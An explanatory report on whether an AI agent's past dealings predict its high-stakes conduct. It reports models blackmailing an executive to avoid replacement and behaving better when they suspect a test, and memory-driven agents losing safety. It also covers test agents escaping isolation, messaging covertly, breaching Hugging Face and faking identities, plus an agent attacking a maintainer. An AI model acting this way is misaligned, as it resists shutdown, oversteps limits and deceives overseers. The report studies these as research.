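An agent should sometimes behave differently when the stakes are higher, but the better it adapts to them, the less a low-stakes trial can show about its high-stakes conduct. A good purchasing manager reads a 200,000-dollar contract more carefully than a receipt for a box of paper. A supplier may program its agent to get human approval for every order above 10,000 dollars. This protects both sides, but a customer who had placed only 50 small orders would not have learned how the approval process works, how long it takes or how often it ends in refusal.

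*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of models becoming less adaptable. The researchers asked models to choose between respecting a user's autonomy and another value. In one low-stakes scenario, a user who has had a bad day at work asks for a resignation letter, and the model can either write it as requested or first take the user through the financial risks. The researchers presented each scenario in 21 wordings and counted a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options.

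The table shows how often the oldest and newest versions they tested in each family chose autonomy.

| Family | Oldest, low stakes | Oldest, high stakes | Newest, low stakes | Newest, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 33% | 10% | 28% | 14% |
| GPT | 23% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok | 31% | 0% | 33% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 67% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

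In five of the six families, the oldest version respected autonomy more when less was at stake. The difference was clearest in DeepSeek, whose oldest version respected autonomy in two-thirds of the low-stakes choices and none of the high-stakes ones, so its low-stakes behaviour would have predicted its high-stakes behaviour very poorly. Low-stakes behaviour is a much better predictor for the newest versions, where the gap between low and high stakes is at most 14 percentage points. In the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, the gap disappeared because the newest version never chose autonomy.

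People in the same study chose autonomy 54 per cent of the time at low stakes and 46 per cent at high stakes. Mitic and colleagues regard the models' change as a loss, since it mostly affects decisions where safety is not at risk. A user who wants help with a resignation letter might agree, even though the newer models are easier to predict. The comparison uses only four scenarios, two at each level, so different scenarios could produce quite different percentages.

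### When a model suspects a test

A simulated large order helps predict how an agent will handle a real one only if the agent treats the simulation as real. The agent may not do so if it recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models in a simulated company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said the situation was a test. This doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the difference, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and the same line of reasoning could have led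 it both to believe the scenario and to choose blackmail.

Other researchers have changed how aware models are of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. In 2025 Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem strengthened or weakened this awareness by altering models' internal activity. This changed behaviour relevant to safety, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another 2025 study, Schoen and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often it acted covertly. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that models which mentioned a test often behaved more safely.

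A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a buyer that finds no mention of a trial in an agent's messages can't conclude that the agent took the order as real. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because the question may prompt it to think of a test for the first time.

High stakes can make a model suspect that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the environment, such as unrealistic replies from tools, from clues in the task. Testers can make the environment more realistic, but many of the risks they study arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test. Some of the better conduct at high stakes in ContextAdapt could come from such suspicion, and might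 therefore not carry over to real emergencies.

Suppose a supplier's agent fails to deliver 2 per cent of the orders it believes are trials and 20 per cent of those it believes are real. It recognises nine in ten trial orders and mistakes one in ten real orders for trials. The buyer will see a failure rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 per cent, in its trials. The rate for real orders will be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.2 per cent, twice what the buyer can accept on the 200,000-dollar order. Running more trials would only make the buyer's estimate of the 3.8 per cent more precise.

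The purchasing agent's 50 small orders have one advantage over such trials, because the buyer wanted the goods and paid for them. But a few small orders from a new customer, each followed by careful checks, can look to the agent much like a trial. Awareness of a test improves some models' conduct and worsens others', so the buyer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from the success rate.

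## Agents whose memory changes what they do

A buyer that places small orders to predict how a supplier's agent will behave can change that behaviour. When the agent completes an order, its controlling code may save a note about it and include the note in the prompt for a later order. The model's weights stay the same, but the agent may then act differently. Unlike a persona that drifts within one conversation, this change carries over to later conversations. The agent's past dealings are then a cause of its later behaviour as well as evidence about it.

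### From a stored case to a new action

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle. After finishing a task, the agent writes a record that pairs the request with what it did. When a new request arrives, a program called a text encoder turns it into a list of numbers, and the agent's code compares this list with the list for each stored request. A common measure is cosine similarity:

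similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here *u* and *v* are the two lists, and a value near 1 means the encoder represents the two requests almost identically. The code inserts the few records with the highest similarity into the prompt as examples to follow.

A customer-service experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how one record in memory can change an agent's behaviour. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, served simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept a memory of its actions and the feedback on them. The experimenters tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted a customer's unreasonable demand for a refund and received a high rating. The code could then retrieve this case from memory when later customers complained. The agent began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety, which had been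 stable, collapsed at round 60.

A trustor that judged this agent on its first 50 rounds would have had no warning, even if it gave recent outcomes more weight. The refunds might even have improved a customer's own record of the agent, while the company that paid for them lost money.

### Evidence that is also a cause

A simple model shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose the supplier's agent starts with two stored orders, one good and one bad. For each new order, its code retrieves a stored order at random, the agent repeats that outcome, and the code stores the result. The Beta formula, which also adds one good and one bad order to the record, then gives the exact chance that the next order succeeds, even though the agent has no fixed success rate for the buyer to discover. (Mathematicians know the process as Pólya's urn.)

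Identical copies of this agent will end up with different success rates, because an early success makes later successes more likely. Each copy's rate settles at a level determined by chance, with every level between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. The long-run rates of two copies differ by 33 percentage points on average.

The buyer has recorded 48 good orders and 2 bad ones, and forecasts a 94 per cent chance of success. If the supplier resets the agent's memory to the original two orders, the true chance drops to 50 per cent. An agent with a fixed success rate would be just as likely to succeed after a reset as before. The buyer cannot tell from the record which kind of agent it has.

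The forecast also fails if the buyer has seen only part of the agent's history. Suppose a courier strike causes half of the agent's next 450 orders, all from other customers, to fail. After the strike, the agent's memory contains 274 good orders out of 502, so the buyer's next order has a 55 per cent chance of success. The buyer saw none of those 450 orders, so its forecast is still 94 per cent.

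Real agents retrieve cases similar to the current one rather than random ones, and a model doesn't always repeat what it reads. Experiments are needed to measure how closely agents follow their records.

### Agents that copy similar cases

Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent began with the same memory in every condition, and the researchers varied only the rule for storing new cases. The table shows each agent's success rate.

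| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health-records agent did three times as well when it stored only checked work as when it stored everything. A track record from one version would have predicted the other's performance very poorly, even though both had the same model and starting memory. The network agent's performance changed much less, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

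The more closely a retrieved request resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar requests often have similar right answers. Stronger evidence comes from a test with the driving agent, in which the researchers kept the retrieved cases the same but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. Performance immediately improved. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions grew over time, because mistakes in memory led to new mistakes, which were stored too.

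Deleting bad records can help, but only if the supplier can identify them. The health-records agent improved from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent when its code deleted cases that had repeatedly led to poor results, as judged against correct answers. When a language model judged the results instead, the same method lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. Even routine deletions from an agent's memory can therefore change how it behaves.

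Many agents also store general rules that they infer from their cases, and a bad rule can return after it is deleted. Suppose the supplier's agent writes itself a rule to skip the stock check for regular customers. The supplier deletes the rule, but the memory still contains dozens of orders in which the agent skipped the check. When the agent next infers rules from its past orders, it may write the same one again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper reports associations between faulty rules and later ones that fit this explanation, but it does not claim to have proved the cause.

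They also compared agents that kept such guidance with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. On simulated household tasks, an agent running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent. Discarding the guidance also helped both models in a simulated online shop, by 12 and 7 percentage points respectively.

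The same memory system can help one model and harm another. Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL, an earlier method that stores rules drawn from experience. On the household tasks, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4 per cent without memory to 88.0 per cent, but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent. If a supplier changed its agent's model but kept its memory, notes that helped the old model could harm the new one.

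### Self-improvement and declining safety

An agent can get better at its job while becoming less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its experience. They also tested how it responded to requests for malicious code. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6 per cent. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent and produced harmful code for 20.6 per cent. Its earlier tasks had been ordinary programming, so nobody could have predicted the change from a record of successful repairs.

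In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new case where that action would be wrong. In one, a medical agent had earned good feedback for reassuring patients, then suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past feedback in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven models acted unsafely in any case. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary experience has this effect.

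Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, and the average rate of unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

Self-improving agents can change other parts of themselves too. When Shao and colleagues let an agent reorganise its own steps to write better code, its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new procedure looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. In models that changed their weights by training on their own data, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

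Gradual decline is easy to miss. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a loss of 1 per cent per generation compounds to about 40 per cent after 50 generations. If a supplier's agent started by delivering 96 per cent of large orders and declined at this rate, it would fall below the purchasing agent's break-even rate after six generations. The 1 per cent rate is assumed, not measured. The same survey also describes systems that seem manageable until they suddenly fail.

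*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations by Lam and colleagues which suggest that an agent's behaviour diverges faster when its experience is more varied. The simulations also suggest a significant change after roughly 1,000 interactions, though the survey treats that figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Separating memory from a changing workload

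When an agent's failures increase over time, the cause may be its memory, or its work may have become harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent on 1,867 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron as it approached its collapse in 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information increased both with and without memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

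To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different points in its history and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. The agent could read the memory but not add to it, so no test affected later ones. They counted a violation only if the agent was safe without memory but unsafe with it, and the unsafe content came from a stored record.

Researchers tested eight memory designs in simulations of a medical practice and a university office, each with about 4,000 interactions. In designs that searched a long history, the share of tests in which memory caused a violation reached 30 to 50 per cent. In a design that kept only recent records, it stayed at around 10 to 20 per cent. The 40 requests used in the tests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these figures overstate the risk in normal use, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward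 trend at lower rates. Shuffling the order of past interactions left most of the increase in place, so the increase depended more on what the agent had stored than on the order.

In one example, an agent's memory summarised two emails as severance payments of 15,000 to 25,000 pounds for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised 20,000 pounds, which nobody had approved. A supplier's agent could make the same mistake with a discount by combining two customers' terms into an offer to a third.

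Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that help software developers and keep notes in plain files. An agent might write a note on how to run a routine check, then follow it in a later session and expose a password. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Violations increased with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, even though the risky note stayed the same. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10 per cent on one platform and 30 per cent on the other, a difference of four tasks out of 20. None of the agents flagged the unsafe behaviour.

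All these records were harmless in themselves, but an attacker can also plant false records in an agent's memory on purpose.

### How a counterpart's record changes a model's choices

The supplier's agent may keep notes on how the buyer has behaved, such as whether it pays on time. These notes can affect the agent's behaviour as much as notes on its own work can. Experimenters have studied this effect by putting a history of earlier moves into the prompt.

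In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games against copies of themselves. Each prompt reported the earlier moves and payoffs. Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B changed their move after more than 90 per cent of rounds. A player that chose at random with a fixed probability would switch at most half the time on average, so these two models' choices must have depended on earlier rounds. After ten rounds of perfect alternation, the Beta formula gives a forecast of 0.5, although anyone who looked at the order of the moves could predict the next one with near certainty.

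Letting the players exchange a one-sentence message before each round reduced switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent on average, although the messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs. The reduction ranged from 8 percentage points for Falcon 3 7B to 83 for Qwen. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made play significantly less steady. The effect on steadiness also depended on the partner's latest move. A buyer's messages could therefore help steady an agent's behaviour, but a message that works after a smooth delivery may not work after a dispute.

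Training can determine how a model interprets the same record. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI assistants. One copy's documents described these users as mostly wanting to help others, while another's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. Each model then received 10 dollars and could send any part of it to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some of it.

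The model first saw a record of the other player's ten exchanges with earlier participants, so this tests reputation rather than direct experience. In some versions, a random device decided how much to return. The table shows the average amount each model sent.

| Record and recipient | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Generous record, a person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
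| Generous record, a user of AI assistants | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous record, a random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative record, a person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative record, a random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The second model sent about half as much to a user of AI assistants as to another person with the same generous record. Its forecast doesn't explain the difference, because after seeing this record both models predicted that the user would return about 15 dollars if sent all 10.

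More evidence of exploitation did not always reduce the amount sent either. After three exploitative exchanges, both models sent nothing, but after ten, the model trained on helpful users sent 4.3 dollars. If each exchange counts as a failure, the Beta forecast would fall from 0.20 to 0.08. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with another model, OLMo, and found many of the same effects, but not all. For example, after an exploitative record, the OLMo version trained on helpful users still sent more to the device than the other version did.

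Models can also make too little use of a record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models advice from two other agents, one of which had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five. The researchers then had the reliable agent answer wrongly and the unreliable one correctly. When a trained Qwen 2.5-3B could see the agents' reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics questions fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent. It should have fallen much further if the model had been relying on the history.

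Ignoring the history helped in this case because the trusted agent had started giving bad advice, as a seller might after building a reputation. But it also made the model depend on how convincing each answer looked, and its accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent when both agents were wrong. An untrained model's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 67.6 per cent when it was made to assess the history before seeing the new question. These tests used models with 3 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues report that leading models reached nearly perfect scores with this method.

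### Consistent with one partner, less predictable for others

Memory can make an agent easier for a regular customer to predict. An agent without memory would treat the buyer's fifty-first order like the first. If the supplier's code retrieves notes by customer, the agent's prompt includes the 48 successful orders in the buyer's record, and experience-following should make another success on a similar order more likely.

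A new customer may place an identical order and get a different result, because the agent retrieves different notes or because the customer is dealing with another copy of the agent that has served other customers. A recommendation from the buyer would describe how the agent treats a customer with a long history of prompt payment. The buyer could also lose that treatment if the supplier cleared the agent's memory or moved the account to a fresh copy.

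For the 200,000-dollar order, the buyer is much like a new customer. None of its past orders is close in size, so the agent may retrieve a large order from another customer as the most similar record. If that customer refused to pay, the agent may demand the full price in advance. If the agent once shipped a large order late and still got a good rating, it may ship late again. The buyer doesn't know about either case, and it can't tell much from its 50 small orders about which one the agent will retrieve.

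The supplier could find out by copying the agent's memory and running a simulated large order against the copy, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their test requests. The test would not change the agent's original memory. But the result would apply only to the agent as it was at the time of the copy, and the next real order could change the agent.

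## What records of deployed agents show

Researchers in a laboratory can copy an agent's memory or replace its model while keeping everything else the same. Once an agent is deployed, providers and operators may change several parts at once, often without telling anyone. Outsiders learn about the effects mainly from repeated tests of the same service and from reports written after an agent has misbehaved.

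### The same name at two dates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early comparison that is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether they could identify which of the same 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

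Half the numbers were prime, but the June version of GPT-4 classified almost all the numbers as not prime. It was right about 2.4 per cent of the primes and 99.8 per cent of the other numbers, so a user who had asked only about numbers that weren't prime would have seen almost no errors. The March version worked through the problem step by step when told to, but the June version just gave an answer, which accounts for most of the decline. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0 per cent.

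OpenAI still offered both versions at the time, so a customer could have stayed with the March one. Customers don't always have that choice. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes a test of harmful persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice while the test was being designed, and Google phased out the earlier versions as it released new ones. In categories such as physical violence, the June 2025 version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier versions.

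*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed while its name stayed the same in the API, the interface through which programs use a model. In August 2025, soon after the launch, the model's negative behaviours in a test called SpiralBench were roughly ten times as strong as its positive ones. In October, the positive behaviours were stronger by a similar factor. The August figures came from SpiralBench's original results and the October ones from a new run, so a difference in procedure could explain part of the gap. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes that less likely.

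Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that comparisons like these need a null test, which shows how much two samples of answers from an unchanged model differ by chance. The purchasing agent has the same problem with much less data. If each order had a constant 93 per cent chance of being delivered by its supplier's agent, two batches of 50 orders would still differ by three or more deliveries about a third of the time. A fall from 48 deliveries to 45 is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

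A change can also stay hidden until someone alters a setting. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a supplier that did this could expose a fault that did not appear in 50 earlier orders.

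### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began updating GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week could have used the old version, the new version, and the new version with a different prompt, all under the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the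 effect to be subtle. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, which gave the update a kind of track record. Measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggested that these users liked it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, although none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update.

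The company had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training the update. In an early assessment, it judged that this had probably contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The ratings measured what people liked, which was a poor guide to whether the model would behave well. A buyer avoids this mistake if it records whether its goods arrived instead of rating how helpful the supplier's agent seemed.

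### How often services change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to monitor many services at once for changes. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities it gives the most likely tokens. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over several requests. In trials on open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

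Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months. The 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks changed nine times in total, or 2.2 times per endpoint per year. The 71 endpoints at Chutes, another host, changed 11 times in total, or 0.8 times per endpoint per year.

Suppose the supplier's agent runs on an endpoint of this kind, changes come at random, and the buyer places one order a week. The chance that the same underlying service handled all 50 orders is 47 per cent at the Chutes rate and 13 per cent at the Fireworks rate. The agent may have behaved the same after a detected change, since the method also picks up new hardware and software that may make no practical difference. The method would miss changes the supplier made to its own prompt, tools or memory. It also works only where a provider reveals token probabilities.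 On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints did so.

A provider can also change the instructions without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

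Providers could remove some of this uncertainty by stating which version they are serving. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose. All nine offer version names that include a date or number, but only two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has moved that name through several versions. It recorded such an upgrade in its public change log, where a careful customer could have found it.

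None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety tests. Six also restrict benchmarking or competitive uses in their terms of use, which may discourage independent testing. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, so their results show how hard it is to check for undisclosed changes but don't measure how often providers make them. The purchasing agent is in a worse position than these providers' customers, because it may not know which provider its supplier uses.

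### When agents went beyond their task

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (about 8 per cent). In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

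The average is 8 per cent, but the figures vary widely between models. The table shows them for Anthropic's Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the others.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even these shares are not reliable failure rates. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The 44 clean runs are also too few to rule out a failure rate of 6 per cent, even if all five models behaved alike.

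AISI had based its precautions partly on how earlier models behaved. It routinely gave agents internet access in these tests so they could download tools, and it had judged the risk acceptable for previous generations. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. The agents in the July exercise were newer and more capable, and one of the two simulated networks was new. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed. AISI is still unsure when the agent knew that it was acting on the real world.

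Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

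The agents' conduct before the Hugging Face incident had given a warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages during training in May, and that an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access late that month. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. A simple success rate would not have helped, because the relevant evidence was how the agents had behaved when a task was hard and they found a way around the restrictions.

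Task difficulty seems to have mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. A record from the other 700 tasks could have looked much more reassuring.

OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during the same kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production code and system prompt. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 per cent of test runs but only 0.1 per cent of ordinary dealings. A customer would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no misconduct in 300 dealings. By the rule of three, that customer could conclude that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent. This would be correct for the production configuration but far too low for the same model in the test.

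Agents also responded differently to the same situation. Some refused to take part in the attack. One recognised that Hugging Face's real systems were outside its task and paused, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead, so its initial restraint did not predict its behaviour later in the same run.

### A rejected contribution

In 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent's account then published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

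When Shambaugh wrote about the reaction a few days later, nobody had claimed the agent, and he could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack. He thought the agent might have acted unprompted. It ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps a description of the agent's personality in a file. Both the owner and the agent can edit this file, and the default text encourages the agent to do so. Shambaugh later published a post called *The Operator Came Forward*, but an operator's account would not by itself show which instruction or edit caused the attack.

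Shambaugh argues that the cause makes little difference to the danger, because an agent that will write such an attack on request is also a threat. But the cause matters considerably for predicting what other agents will do. If the owner ordered the attack, other people's agents with the same model and software might never do anything similar, but many might if the default personality file and a rejection were enough to cause it. A single case can't settle this, and nobody has counted how many agents accepted a rejection quietly. The case does show that such an attack can happen, and that a record of accepted contributions would not have shown how the agent reacts to rejection.

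### Missing successes and missing configurations

Incident reports exist because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents behave well. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them (58 per cent) joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the share of all agents that joined was 3.5 per cent if there were 20,000 and 0.8 per cent if there were 90,000. METR's transcripts cover only agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how those agents differed from the ones that never found it.

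The number of failures is uncertain too. AISI discovered its incident because its security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR had so many long transcripts that it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and it warns that some errors probably remain. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more misconduct than one that does not, so a buyer that only counted published incidents might prefer the less careful company.

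Readers also need to know how the agent was configured. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. OpenAI and AISI disclosed much of this, but the configurations they describe were not on sale. Their reports are therefore weak evidence of how often a supplier's agent would misbehave on an ordinary order, but they do show that removing safeguards can make a good record irrelevant.

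None of these studies and reports links an agent's earlier ratings to the outcomes of its later dealings, which would be the most direct test of a trust score. A suitable dataset would include successful dealings as well as failures, and would record the agent's score before each dealing, its configuration, the sum at stake and the result. Researchers could then check whether agents with a score of about 0.95 delivered 95 per cent of their next large orders. With about 50 such orders, spread across suppliers so that one faulty configuration didn't affect them all, they could usually distinguish a true rate of 95 per cent from one of 85 per cent.

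Ordinary trading records would not fully show whether low scores are as informative as high ones, because buyers tend to give large orders only to agents they already trust. If an agent with a score of 0.6 never receives a large order, nobody can find out whether it would have delivered. Some buyers would have to place large orders with low-scoring agents, perhaps with a deposit or insurance to cover the loss.

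## Whether models have a stable character or only personas called up by context

A buyer that uses an agent's small orders to predict how it will handle a large one assumes that the same character will handle both. Researchers disagree about whether language models have a stable character. Some think a model can play many characters, or personas, and that the text it receives determines which one appears. Others think training gives it a default character that persists in most situations.

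### A model that can play many parts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a language model to a performer in improvised theatre. The paper focuses on base models, which have learned only to predict how a text continues. A developer can turn a base model into a simple assistant by placing a short script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and includes a sample of its conversation, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. Everything the user adds extends the script, so the character can change during the conversation.

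"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) argues that a model doesn't settle on one character at the start of a conversation. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model only has to make each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, several characters may fit the conversation so far, and each reply narrows the range.

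On this account, a forecast has to average over the characters that fit the context:

chance of delivery = Σ_c P(c | context) × P(delivery | c, context)

Here *c* stands for a character. Suppose only two characters fit the supplier's prompt, a careful one that delivers 99 per cent of orders and a careless one that delivers 20 per cent. If small orders call up the careful character 96 per cent of the time, the agent delivers 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.20, or about 96 per cent of them, which matches the buyer's record. The large order is worth placing only if the chance of getting the careful character is at least 90 per cent. If the text of a large order lowers that chance to 80 per cent, the delivery rate falls to 83 per cent, and the buyer could not learn this from the record.

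The account also predicts that failures will cluster within conversations. Once the agent fails to deliver, the conversation includes that failure and so fits the careless character better. By Bayes' rule, the careful character's share drops from 96 to 23 per cent, and the chance of delivering the next order in that conversation drops to 38 per cent. In a new conversation, the chance of delivery returns to 96 per cent, unless the agent's memory carries the failure over. An agent with one fixed character would be as likely to deliver after a failure as before it. A buyer could check for this difference by recording which orders shared a conversation, although a strike or a stock shortage would also produce clusters.

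Memory could also make a role last longer. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats an assistant's stated wish to preserve itself as role play, but suggests that a longer lifetime and persistent memory could make playing a self more like having one.

### A default character

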